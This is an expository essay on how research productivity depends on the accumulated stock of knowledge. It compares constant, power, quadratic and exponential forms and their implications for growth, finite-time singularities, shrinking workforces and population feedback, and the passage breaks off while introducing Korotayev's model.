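# How research productivity depends on accumulated knowledge: constant, linear, quadratic and exponential forms, their consequences and the evidence

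## What does it mean for research productivity to depend on knowledge?

Research productivity is the amount of new knowledge that one researcher adds in a year. Anyone who models progress over long periods has to specify how it changes as knowledge accumulates. Existing knowledge can make the next discovery easier, since a chemist today has instruments, databases and theories that a chemist of 1826 lacked. It can also mean that the easy discoveries have already been made, such as the new element, bromine, that Antoine Balard found in seawater that year. The net effect determines whether a constant number of researchers would make knowledge grow by the same amount each year, grow by the same percentage each year, or approach infinity at a definite date. A model that reaches infinity must become inaccurate before that date.

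Growth economists have argued about this since the 1990s, partly because policy depends on it. If productivity rises in exact proportion to knowledge, a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the rate of growth. If productivity rises more slowly than knowledge, the same subsidy raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate, as Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, explain. Modellers of world population have also studied the question. For a long stretch of history, population grew hyperbolically, meaning that its percentage growth rate rose as population rose, and Dolgonosov (2016), in *Knowledge production and world population dynamics*, set out to explain that pattern through laws of knowledge production. Most recently, forecasters of artificial intelligence have taken up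 the question because they want to know whether AI systems that do AI research would set off a lasting acceleration or a burst that fades. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a condition for the acceleration from a growth model, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied the economists' equation to the efficiency of AI algorithms.

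### The basic equation

All of these people work with some version of one equation:

dq/dt = w(q) · N

Here q is the knowledge stock, the amount of knowledge accumulated so far, and N is the number of researchers. The function w(q) is research productivity, and dq/dt is the rate at which the whole workforce adds to the stock. Suppose 100 researchers share a stock of 1,000 results and each adds 2 results a year, so together they add 200 a year. How much they add in later years depends on how w changes as the stock grows past 1,000, which the equation doesn't specify until someone chooses a form for w.

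Economists usually write A for the stock of knowledge. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) writes the equation as Ȧ = ν(A)·L, where Ȧ is new knowledge per unit of time, L is the number of researchers and ν(A) is the number of ideas each researcher can produce. The notation with q and w comes from population modelling. Dolgonosov (2025) uses it in *Modeling the Knowledge Production Function Based on Bibliometric Information*, with N as the whole population, assuming that knowledge producers are a constant share of it.

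The equation makes two simplifying assumptions. First, w does not depend directly on the calendar date, so a researcher's productivity changes only when the stock of knowledge changes. Second, no knowledge flows in from outside. This is harmless for the world as a whole, but Dolgonosov warns that a single country would need an extra term for what it learns from others. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, makes the same point with Luxembourg and Singapore, which do not rely only on their own researchers' ideas.

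### Four forms, and a family that contains three of them

In their models of world population, Okuducu and Aral (2017), in *Knowledge based dynamic human population models*, tried four forms for w:

- Constant, w = c. Each researcher adds the same amount however much people already know.
- Linear, w = c·q. Productivity is proportional to the stock, so twice the knowledge means twice the productivity.
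- Quadratic, w = c·q². Twice the knowledge means four times the productivity.
- Exponential, w = c·exp(a·q). Every extra block of knowledge of a given size multiplies productivity by the same factor.

The number c sets the scale. For productivity to be 2 results per researcher at a stock of 1,000 results, c must be 2 in the constant form, 0.002 in the linear form and 0.000002 in the quadratic form. The exponential form gives the same productivity with, for example, c = 1 and a = 0.000693, in which case every additional 1,000 results doubles productivity.

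A single expression, the power form, covers the constant, linear and quadratic cases and everything between them:

w = c·q^φ

The knowledge exponent φ is 0 for constant productivity, 1 for linear and 2 for quadratic. Doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies productivity by 2^φ, so φ = ½ means a gain of about 41 per cent. φ can also be negative, in which case productivity falls as knowledge grows. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. He calls the effect when φ is above 0 "standing on shoulders". φ measures only the net effect, so a value of 0 can mean that past discoveries don't affect productivity or, as Abdih and Joutz note, that the help and the hindrance cancel exactly.

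The exponential form is a limit of the family rather than a member of it, because it has no fixed φ. Dolgonosov derives it by taking productivity proportional to (1 + a·q/φ)^φ and letting φ grow without bound, which gives exp(a·q).

The forms all start at the same point and diverge as the stock of knowledge doubles and then doubles again. Each cell below gives results per researcher per year and, in brackets, that number as a percentage of the stock.

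| Stock | Constant (φ = 0) | φ = ½ | Linear (φ = 1) | Quadratic (φ = 2) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 (0.20%) | 2 (0.20%) | 2 (0.20%) | 2 (0.20%) | 2 (0.20%) |
| 2,000 | 2 (0.10%) | 2.8 (0.14%) | 4 (0.20%) | 8 (0.40%) | 4 (0.20%) |
| 4,000 | 2 (0.05%) | 4 (0.10%) | 8 (0.20%) | 32 (0.80%) | 16 (0.40%) |
| 8,000 | 2 (0.025%) | 5.7 (0.07%) | 16 (0.20%) | 128 (1.6%) | 256 (3.2%) |

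At 2,000 results, the exponential and linear forms give exactly the same productivity. By 8,000, the exponential form has overtaken the quadratic. Someone with data on only one doubling of the stock of results could easily mistake one form for another.

### What "linear" refers to

The most common confusion in this subject is over the word "linear", which describes how productivity depends on the stock, not how the stock grows over time. With w = 0.002·q and N = 100, the basic equation becomes dq/dt = 0.2·q. The stock then grows exponentially, at a continuously compounded rate of 20 per cent a year, and doubles about every three and a half years. With constant productivity, 200 results are added every year, so the stock grows in a straight line.

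"Quadratic" and "exponential" also mean different things when applied to productivity and to growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to a power φ. Growth is linear if φ is 0, quadratic if φ is ½, and exponential if φ is 1. If φ is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. Quadratic productivity (φ = 2) therefore produces a singularity rather than quadratic growth. Exponential productivity also produces a singularity, rather than exponential growth.

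Productivity can be linear in knowledge without being proportional to it. Dolgonosov fits the linear function w = w₀(1 + h·q) to the world's patents, where w is productivity and q is the stock of knowledge. Productivity is w₀ even when the stock is zero, so it rises less than in proportion to the stock. In that fit, a fivefold rise in the stock, from 10 million to 50 million patents, multiplies productivity by only 2.3.

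### Productivity can rise while percentage growth falls

People who say that research is becoming more or less productive may mean any of several quantities. One is productivity itself, w(q), in results per researcher. Another is total new knowledge per year, w(q)·N, which can rise simply because there are more researchers. A third is the percentage growth of the stock of knowledge, w(q)·N/q. Dividing that by the number of researchers gives w(q)/q, the proportional productivity, shown in brackets in the table. Some economists call w(q)/q "research productivity", which causes a lot of confusion.

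If φ = ½ and the stock rises from 1,000 results to 4,000 while the workforce stays at 100, each researcher adds 4 results a year instead of 2, and total annual output rises from 200 to 400. Because output has only doubled while the stock has quadrupled, the stock's annual growth rate falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, and each researcher's contribution to growth falls from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Research productivity has therefore doubled if measured as results per researcher but halved if measured as the growth rate per researcher, and both calculations are correct. The field would need 200 researchers to return to 20 per cent growth.

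Productivity varies as q^φ, so it rises with the stock of knowledge, q, whenever φ is above 0. Proportional productivity varies as q^(φ−1), so it falls as the stock grows whenever φ is below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, productivity therefore rises while proportional productivity falls.

Computer chips are an extreme real example. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010. Jones reports that by the end of that period a doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s, so proportional productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. But two-year doublings over 39 years multiply the transistor count by roughly 700,000, so the number of transistors that each researcher's work added per chip had risen some 40,000 times. The corresponding φ is about 0.8. When economists write that ideas are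 getting harder to find, they usually mean that proportional productivity has fallen, as it did for chips, not that researchers achieve less in absolute terms. For the United States economy as a whole, though, Jones's rough figure for φ is −2, which means that absolute gains per researcher also shrink as productivity in the economy rises.

Much of this literature reports a different exponent, β, which applies to the percentage growth rate. For example, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write growth as proportional to q^(−β). Since β = 1 − φ, a β of 0.2 for chips is the same finding as a φ of 0.8. A positive β means only that φ is below 1, though it can sound as if research is in decline.

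### Increasing returns to the knowledge stock

Knowledge has increasing returns when doubling the stock more than doubles research productivity, which in the power form requires φ above 1. Productivity can rise without increasing returns, as it does in the chip example. Returns are increasing only if w(q)/q rises with the stock, which means that a constant number of researchers would make knowledge grow at an ever higher percentage rate.

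Cunningham and colleagues state the definition as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If a 1 per cent larger stock of knowledge raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, with the same research labour, the growth rate rises. At exactly 1 per cent the growth rate is constant, and below that it falls. In the power form the elasticity is φ, but this wider definition also covers forms whose elasticity changes as knowledge grows. In the exponential form the elasticity is a·q, which in the example above is 0.69 at 1,000 results, passes 1 at about 1,440 and reaches 5.5 at 8,000. Increasing returns can thus be absent at one level of knowledge and present at another. They can also disappear again, and Cunningham and colleagues note that acceleration at one moment does not imply acceleration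 for ever.

The condition "with the same research labour" matters, because adding researchers is a separate matter with its own exponent. The fuller equation is

dq/dt = c · N^λ · q^φ

where the input exponent λ measures what happens when more people work at the same time on the same stock. The basic equation has λ = 1, so that twice the researchers produce twice the results. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. With λ = ½, going from 100 researchers to 200 raises the yearly total from 200 results to about 283, and output per researcher falls from 2 to 1.4 although nobody has run short of ideas. Since workforces and knowledge have mostly grown together, crowding of this sort is easy to mistake for a low φ. The figure of −2 for the United States takes λ to be 1. With λ at ½, the same steady growth rates would imply a φ of about −0.5.

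"Increasing returns to scale" describes the effect of increasing knowledge and other inputs together, whereas increasing returns to the knowledge stock concerns knowledge alone. Jones derives increasing returns to scale from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A firm can double its output of computer chips by building a second identical factory, without inventing the chip again. If the stock of knowledge doubles as well, output more than doubles. This holds for quite modest values of φ. Research itself can also have increasing returns to scale. With λ = 1 and φ = ½, doubling both the researchers and the stock multiplies new knowledge by 2.8, even though doubling the stock alone multiplies it by only 1.4. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, with φ equal to 1, and Jones's, with φ below 1, both have increasing returns to scale, but neither has increasing returns to the knowledge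 stock.

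## What does each form imply when the number of researchers is given?

Knowledge can change the number of researchers, for instance by feeding a larger population. It is easier to begin with a workforce that stays constant, or that grows or shrinks for reasons of its own, because the basic equation then has a general solution. Dividing both sides of dq/dt = w(q)·N by w(q) separates knowledge from people:

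dq / w(q) = N · dt

If one researcher adds w(q) units a year, a unit of new knowledge costs 1/w(q) person-years. Adding up that cost from the starting stock q₀ to a later stock q gives the price, in person-years, of getting from one to the other. Adding up the right-hand side gives the person-years that researchers have worked since the start, which is the cumulative research input S. The two totals have to match:

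∫ dx / w(x), taken from q₀ to q, = S

Dolgonosov abbreviates this to F(q) = S. One finds the stock at any date by adding up the person-years worked by then and solving for q.

The size of the workforce matters only through S. If the input exponent λ is 1, 100 researchers working for 50 years and 200 working for 25 end up with the same stock, because both groups put in 5,000 person-years. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and S counts N^λ for each year instead of N, so the 200 achieve less in their 25 years than the 100 do in their 50.

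Each form has an integral simple enough to solve by hand:

- Constant, w = c: q = q₀ + c·S
- Linear, w = c·q: q = q₀ · exp(c·S)
- Power, w = c·q^φ with φ other than 1: q = [q₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·c·S]^(1/(1−φ))
- Quadratic, w = c·q²: q = q₀ / (1 − c·q₀·S)
- Exponential, w = c·exp(a·q): q = q₀ − (1/a) · ln(1 − a·w₀·S), where w₀ is productivity at the start

The constant and linear solutions give a finite stock for any finite S. The quadratic and exponential solutions give an infinite stock after a finite amount of work, because the quadratic solution's denominator falls to zero when S reaches 1/(c·q₀) and the exponential solution's logarithm diverges when S reaches 1/(a·w₀).

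### One example, worked through

Let the stock of knowledge start at 1, so later figures are multiples of the initial stock. The workforce stays at 100 researchers and initially adds 1 per cent a year to the stock, so each researcher's initial productivity is 0.0001 units a year. In the exponential form, let a = 1. All the forms then start with the same stock and the same productivity, and differ only in how productivity changes as the stock grows.

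| Year | Person-years (S) | Constant | φ = ½ | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 | 3.30 |
| 99 | 9,900 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 | 5.61 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |
| 200 | 20,000 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | – | – |

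With constant productivity the stock gains 0.01 every year, so its growth rate falls from 1 per cent to half a per cent by year 100. With linear productivity the growth rate stays at 1 per cent. Values of φ between 0 and 1 give results between these two. At φ = ½ the growth rate falls towards zero, but the stock still grows without limit, reaching 36 in year 1,000 and about 2,600 in year 10,000.

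Groth, Koch and Steger (2024), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, complain that growth theory tends to recognise only exponential growth and stagnation. They propose a wider class of regular paths, on which the growth rate declines at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself. The power form with a fixed workforce follows such a path, with 1 − φ as the factor of proportionality. When φ = ½ and the growth rate is 1 per cent, for example, the growth rate is falling by half a per cent of its own value each year. As φ falls from 1, these paths cover the whole range between exponential growth and complete stagnation.

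Any φ above 1 produces a singularity. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, make the same point about a population whose growth rate rises as any positive power of its size, however small. If g₀ is the initial growth rate and the workforce is fixed, the stock of knowledge becomes infinite after 1/((φ−1)·g₀) years. In the example, this takes 100 years for φ = 2, 200 years for φ = 1.5 and 10,000 years for φ = 1.01. After the first century, the stock is 2.73 with φ = 1.01 and 2.72 with the linear form, so people living through either case could not tell which one they were in for a very long time, even though only the first has a singularity.

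The date of the singularity also depends on the starting stock of knowledge. With quadratic productivity and the same c, a starting stock of 1.1 instead of 1 brings the singularity forward from year 100 to year 91. Johansen and Sornette call such singularities "movable" for this reason, and interpret them as signs of an approaching change of regime.

### Why exponential productivity looks harmless until almost the end

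In year 50 the stock under the exponential form is less than 3 per cent larger than under the linear form, and it is growing by only 1.2 per cent a year. Its growth rate is still only 3 per cent in year 90, but by year 100 the solution no longer exists.

The exponential form starts slowly because its elasticity, a·q, is only 1 at a stock of 1, the same as in the linear form. The elasticity reaches 2, the quadratic form's constant value, only when the stock has doubled, which takes 63 years. At equal stocks, the exponential form's productivity stays below the quadratic form's until the stock passes 3.5, in year 92.

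Each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth, the quadratic stock is multiplied by ten, while the exponential stock gains only 2.3. With one day left, the quadratic stock is about 36,500 and the exponential stock is 11.5. With one second left, the quadratic stock has passed three billion and the exponential stock is just under 23. Ord describes the exponential form as lagging behind any hyperbola until the final instant, when it catches up.

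The explosion is therefore almost entirely in the speed of discovery. With a year to go, researchers are adding knowledge at a rate of one starting stock per year, and with a second to go, one starting stock per second. Any limit on how fast people can run an experiment or read a result would stop this process while the stock was still a modest multiple of its starting value. Under quadratic productivity, the stock grows a good deal larger before it meets such a limit. This is little comfort to a forecaster, because the exponential form gives so little warning. With one year left, its stock is growing by 18 per cent a year, against 100 per cent for the quadratic form.

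The two forms reach infinity in the same year, year 100, only because a is set to 1. With a = 2, the exponential form would reach infinity in year 50, and with a = ½, in year 200.

### A test for singularities

There is a general way to tell which forms of w lead to infinity in finite time. Since 1/w(q) is the price of the next unit of knowledge, the price of an infinite stock is

∫ dq / w(q), taken from q₀ to infinity

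If the integral is finite, a finite number of person-years produces an infinite stock, and a fixed workforce reaches it on a definite date. If the integral is infinite, no finite amount of work produces an infinite stock. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply this test to AI systems that improve themselves. They call the expression the Osgood integral, after the mathematician William Osgood, while Ord calls its convergence the blow-up condition. Ord adds that w must stay above zero at every stock along the way, because knowledge would stop growing if productivity fell to zero, even if w were positive at larger stocks.

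Timing successive doublings of the stock in the example illustrates the test. Under linear productivity, every doubling takes 69 years, so the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. Under quadratic productivity, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, then 12.5, and the total never exceeds 100 years no matter how many doublings are added. A singularity therefore requires doubling times to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

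Doubling times can keep falling without the stock reaching infinity in a finite time. An example is w = c·q·log q, using natural logarithms. Proportional productivity, w/q, rises with the stock, so this form has increasing returns to the knowledge stock once log q is above zero. A stock of exactly 1 would never grow, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If the stock starts at 2.72, where the logarithm is 1, and initially grows at 1 per cent a year, the first four doublings take about 53, 34, 26 and 20 years. Doubling times keep falling after that, but eventually only about as fast as the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, whose sum grows without limit, so the stock remains finite at every date.

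It grows faster than any exponential, reaching 1.91 times its starting value in year 50, 4.30 times in year 90, 595 times in year 200 and about 194 million times in year 300. The growth rate rises exponentially, from 1 per cent at the start to 2.7 per cent after a century and 20 per cent after three centuries. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth.

### Between exponential growth and a singularity

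Ord's paper is largely about such in-between cases. He gives an endless family of them, starting with q·log q and q·log q·log(log q), each adding one more nested logarithm. They produce double exponentials, triple exponentials and still faster growth without a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 creates one. For example, with w = c·q·(log q)², the same starting stock of 2.72 and the same initial growth of 1 per cent, the stock reaches infinity in year 100. By year 90 it has grown more than 8,000-fold, far more than under the quadratic or the exponential form.

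A modeller who assumes the power form at the outset excludes these cases, because within that form all growth faster than exponential has a singularity. If growth rates are rising, the modeller will conclude that the growth is hyperbolic, though only the assumption supports that conclusion. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would follow exp(0.05·t²), with t in months. It would become enormous but remain finite at every date.

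Ord regards the band just above exponential growth, which includes q·log q, as narrow as long as feedback is continuous, though wider than the usual argument implies. Economists often dismiss exactly exponential growth as a knife edge because it needs φ to be exactly 1, and a band just above it seems even less likely. Ord replies that this reasoning assumes the power form and then draws φ at random. Someone who doesn't know the form of w, and gives q·log q some chance of being right, will find the band somewhat wider. That form could arise when its two factors have different origins. In Ord's example, the stock is a population of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they gain a little from one another's work. He notes that duplicated effort or the exhaustion of easy discoveries could push a process out of the band.

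His stronger argument is that the basic equation lets every discovery raise productivity instantly, whereas real research proceeds in rounds. Suppose the 100 researchers in the quadratic example share their results only on 1 January, so that their productivity throughout a year depends on the stock at the start of that year. In year 100, when the continuous equation gives infinity, the stock is about 30. It reaches about 400 in year 105 and more than 20 million in year 108. The stock grows extremely fast, but it stays finite because each year adds a finite amount.

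A singularity can return only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are over within two years, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to an unlimited length of time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. On that view, strongly increasing returns normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Ord's view seems right for any process in which somebody has to build, test or publish before the next person can benefit. The singularity in the continuous equation is then best understood as a date by which the length of a round will have begun to matter.

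A record of past research cannot settle by itself whether the stock will diverge, because the integral runs to infinity and the record covers only a finite range of stocks. In year 99 of the worked example, the exponential form has reached 5.61 times its starting stock and q·log q, which never diverges, has reached 5.43 times. q·log q had been ahead until the year before, even though the exponential form diverges within a year of this point. Ord accepts that an elasticity above 1, measured over some range, is evidence in favour of an explosion, but without strong assumptions about the form of w it can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

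### A workforce that grows

The number of researchers has not stayed fixed, of course. Let it grow at a constant rate n, for no reason connected with knowledge. In the fuller equation, dq/dt = c·N^λ·q^φ, the growth rate of the stock is

g = c · N^λ · q^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, two forces pull on this rate. The growing workforce raises N^λ at the rate λn, while the growing stock lowers q^(φ−1) at the rate (1−φ)·g. The growth rate holds steady only when the two cancel, which gives the central formula of what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

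g = λn / (1 − φ)

The growth rate of knowledge tends back toward the rate given by the formula. If knowledge grows faster than that, the growing stock slows growth by more than the new researchers speed it up, so the growth rate falls. The opposite happens if knowledge grows more slowly.

With n = 1 per cent and λ = 1, long-run growth is 0.5 per cent a year for φ = −1, 1 per cent for φ = 0 and 2 per cent for φ = 0.5. With λ = ½, all three figures halve. If the workforce in the worked example now grows by 1 per cent a year from its initial 100, the growth rate of the stock changes as follows.

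| φ | Start | Year 100 | Year 200 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 0.61% | 0.54% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.46% | 1.76% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | rises without limit |
| 2 | 1% | – | – | infinite stock in year 69 |

At φ = 1 a larger stock of knowledge no longer slows its own growth rate. The growth rate is proportional to N^λ, so it rises at the rate λn for as long as the workforce grows. The stock then follows the same doubly exponential path that q·log q produced with a fixed workforce, reaching 1.91 times its starting value in year 50 and 595 times in year 200. A historian would need to know the number of researchers, as well as the record of the stock, to tell whether returns to knowledge were increasing or were only proportional while more people went into research.

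For φ = 2, the extra people bring the singularity forward from year 100 to year 69, when the growing workforce completes the same 10,000 person-years. Extra people cannot create a singularity if the form of w doesn't already contain one, because an infinite stock would then require infinitely many person-years, and even an exponentially growing workforce completes only a finite number by any given date. Jafari and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary over time in any way, provided the total over every finite period is finite.

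When φ is below 1, long-run growth depends entirely on growth in the number of researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives the formula in a model that also includes capital and production workers, and applies it to the past. Human biology limits how fast a population can grow, so in this theory it also limits how fast knowledge and income could have grown, to a rate of a similar order. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) still treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, though the strength of the effect varies with how people divide their resources between research and other uses.

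How much a one-off increase in the number of researchers raises the stock of knowledge also depends on φ. Jones shows that, on the steady path, the stock is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ/(1−φ). With λ = 1, permanently doubling the share of people who do research eventually makes the stock 4 times what it would otherwise have been if φ is 0.5, 2 times if φ is 0 and 1.4 times if φ is −1.

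### Does the formula leave out past generations?

Dolgonosov objects to this theory at its root. Integrating the steady-growth formula gives

q = k · N^(λ/(1−φ))

with k a constant, so the stock of knowledge appears to depend only on the people doing research today. That cannot be right, he argues, since the work of earlier generations also contributed, and the equation must contain a term that adds up their contributions.

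He is right about the equation he criticises. Suppose φ = 0 and λ = 1, and half of all researchers retire tomorrow without replacement. If q = k·N held at every moment, half of all knowledge would disappear with them. In the full solution, existing knowledge remains and new knowledge is added at half the previous rate.

Jones states q = k·N^(λ/(1−φ)) only for the balanced growth path, on which everything has been growing at constant rates, so earlier workforces can be inferred from the present one. If the number of researchers has grown by 1 per cent a year for a very long time, the total person-years worked come to 100 times the present workforce. With 2 per cent growth, they come to 50 times. Today's N therefore stands in for cumulative input in the equation. Away from the balanced growth path, one has to use the general solution, F(q) = S, which includes past input explicitly. Dolgonosov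 derives this solution and uses it to fit his model to data, but it also follows from Jones's equation.

The objection still matters in practice, because economies can spend a very long time away from the steady path. Jones calculates how long growth takes to move halfway to its long-run rate. If growth starts at 2 per cent and the long-run rate is 1 per cent, this takes 14 years when φ is −2, his rough figure for the United States economy, and 203 years when φ is 0.8, as for computer chips. In the worked example, where φ is 0.5, growth takes 110 years to rise from 1 per cent to 1.5. The formula describes even the recent past poorly. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of the rise in American income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a growing share of people in research and a better match of people to jobs, none of which can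 continue indefinitely. Dolgonosov's criticism applies fully to any direct use of q = k·N^(λ/(1−φ)) for centuries in which populations stalled, crashed and recovered.

### A workforce that shrinks

The steady-growth formula fails when the population declines. With n = −1 per cent, λ = 1 and φ = 0, it gives a knowledge growth rate of −1 per cent a year, but the stock of knowledge cannot fall, because the basic equation has no term for forgetting. The general solution avoids this error.

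Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens when the number of researchers falls, because a shrinking world population had become a real possibility. In the 2019 United Nations figures he used, women in high-income countries were having 1.7 children on average, while a constant population needs slightly more than two. If the number of researchers starts at N and falls by a constant percentage η each year, there are always some researchers left, but the total person-years they will ever work is finite, N/η. A workforce of 100 that declines by 1 per cent a year has 10,000 person-years ahead of it, as many as a constant workforce of 100 provides in a century.

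A finite total of person-years moves knowledge only a finite distance along F(q). When productivity is linear, knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, whereas with a constant population it would grow exponentially for ever. If knowledge is growing by 1 per cent a year at the start and the population is falling by 1 per cent, Jones finds that income per person ends up about 2.7 times as high as today. With values of φ nearer to those he considers realistic, it ends up only 60 to 90 per cent higher. He calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards settle at a fixed level while the population dwindles away. A constant number of researchers, however small, avoids this ceiling because it adds person-years without limit, and for every φ in the power family the stock of knowledge then eventually passes any given level.

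Under each form, whether the stock of knowledge levels off depends on how many person-years of research an infinite stock would require, compared with how many are still to come. The final stocks in the worked example are listed below.

| Annual decline in workforce | Total person-years | Constant | φ = ½ | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
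| 1% | 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite in year 139 | infinite in year 139 |

If total research effort is finite, the stock of knowledge always levels off under constant productivity, linear productivity and everything between them, because an infinite stock would take infinitely many person-years. The same is true of q·log q, despite its increasing returns. Under the quadratic and exponential forms, it levels off only if total effort stays below the 10,000 person-years at which the stock becomes infinite. If the number of researchers declines by 2 per cent a year, the total does stay below that limit, and the final stocks are those that a constant workforce would have reached in year 50.

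The 1 per cent row is the borderline, where the researchers' total work approaches 10,000 person-years but never reaches it. Quadratic productivity then makes the stock grow by exactly 1 per cent a year for ever, while exponential productivity makes it rise in a straight line. The steady-growth formula also gives 1 per cent for the quadratic case, since n and 1 − φ are both negative. But this balance doesn't correct itself as it does when φ is below 1. Knowledge levels off if the workforce declines slightly faster than 1 per cent a year, and reaches infinity at a definite date if the workforce declines slightly more slowly.

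## What changes when knowledge also raises the number of researchers?

So far the workforce has either stayed constant or changed independently of knowledge. But knowledge can also raise the number of researchers. Better farming feeds more people, some of whom do research, and a richer country can afford more laboratories. Knowledge then affects both how much each researcher adds and how many researchers there are. Research productivity, w(q), describes only the first effect, so its form alone no longer determines whether knowledge will reach infinity.

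### Adding the two effects together

Suppose the number of researchers is proportional to q^γ. The exponent γ measures how strongly the workforce responds to knowledge: a 1 per cent larger stock brings about γ per cent more researchers. Putting this into the fuller equation, dq/dt = c·N^λ·q^φ, makes the growth of knowledge proportional to a single power of the stock:

dq/dt ∝ q^(φ + λγ)

The combined exponent, φ + λγ, now determines how knowledge grows, as φ did when the workforce was fixed. Knowledge grows exponentially if this exponent equals 1 and becomes infinite in finite time if it exceeds 1.

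If φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and γ = 0.75, the combined exponent is 1.25. When the stock doubles, each researcher adds 41 per cent more than before, which is a smaller percentage of the larger stock. But there are also 68 per cent more researchers, so together they add 2.38 times as much each year. Because the stock has only doubled, its growth rate rises by 19 per cent. If the stock starts at 1, with 100 researchers and growth of 1 per cent a year, the numbers develop as follows.

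| Year | Researchers | Stock | Growth per researcher | Growth rate | Stock if the workforce stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 237 | 3.16 | 0.0056% | 1.33% | 2.25 |
| 200 | 800 | 16 | 0.0025% | 2% | 4 |
| 300 | 6,400 | 256 | 0.0006% | 4% | 6.25 |
| 350 | 51,200 | 4,096 | 0.00016% | 8% | 7.56 |
| 400 | infinite | infinite | – | – | 9 |

Proportional productivity (fourth column) falls throughout, yet the stock of knowledge becomes infinite in year 400. With φ at 0.5, the stock would stay finite if the workforce grew exponentially at a rate that didn't depend on knowledge. Here the workforce also becomes infinite, so it can complete the infinitely many person-years required. Someone who saw only the growth rates might wrongly conclude that φ was above 1.

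The result is sensitive to crowding. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the combined exponent drops to 0.875 and the growth rate declines. Semi-endogenous theory gives a steady growth rate of λn/(1 − φ), with n set outside the model. If n is instead γ times the growth rate of knowledge, steady positive growth is possible only when φ + λγ is exactly 1.

The feedback can run through capital (buildings and equipment) instead of population growth. Johansen and Sornette work out a case with a constant population, in which research uses capital and people save part of their output to build more of it. Knowledge raises output, so people build more capital, which speeds up research. A singularity then requires φ plus the exponent on research capital to exceed 1. With φ at 0.5, an exponent of 0.6 on capital is enough, although neither knowledge nor capital would produce a singularity alone.

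### Different assumptions, the same population curve

Most models of this feedback are meant to explain the history of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that estimates of past population lay close to a hyperbola. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2009) gives their formula as roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years remaining until 2026, which yields 1.4 billion for 1900, 2.7 billion for 1960 and infinity for 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, but a theory of knowledge and population still has to explain why the formula fitted for so long. The yearly increase on such a curve is proportional to the square of the population, so the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population does.

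Dolgonosov derived the hyperbolic population curve from constant productivity in 2016, and *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (Dolgonosov, 2020) sets out the equations again. Each person produces w units of knowledge a year, so a population of N produces v = w·N. Using a principle of least action, borrowed from physics, Dolgonosov derives that production grows at a rate proportional to its own square, dv/dt = k·v², if nothing limits it. Because w is constant, population then grows as dN/dt = k·w·N², which gives the hyperbola.

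This contains a strong assumption about how knowledge raises population. Dividing dv/dt by dq/dt, which is v, leaves dv/dq = k·v, and therefore

N = N₀ · exp(k·(q − q₀))

Each additional unit of knowledge multiplies the population by the same factor, however much people already know. With constant productivity, the stock of knowledge then grows at the rate w·N₀·exp(k·(q − q₀)), the same equation as for a fixed workforce with exponential productivity. Constant productivity therefore now produces a singularity, whereas with a fixed workforce it gave only straight-line growth.

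Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, gets the same kind of curve from linear productivity. His two equations simplify a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer:

dN/dt = a·(b·K − N)·N

dK/dt = c·N·K

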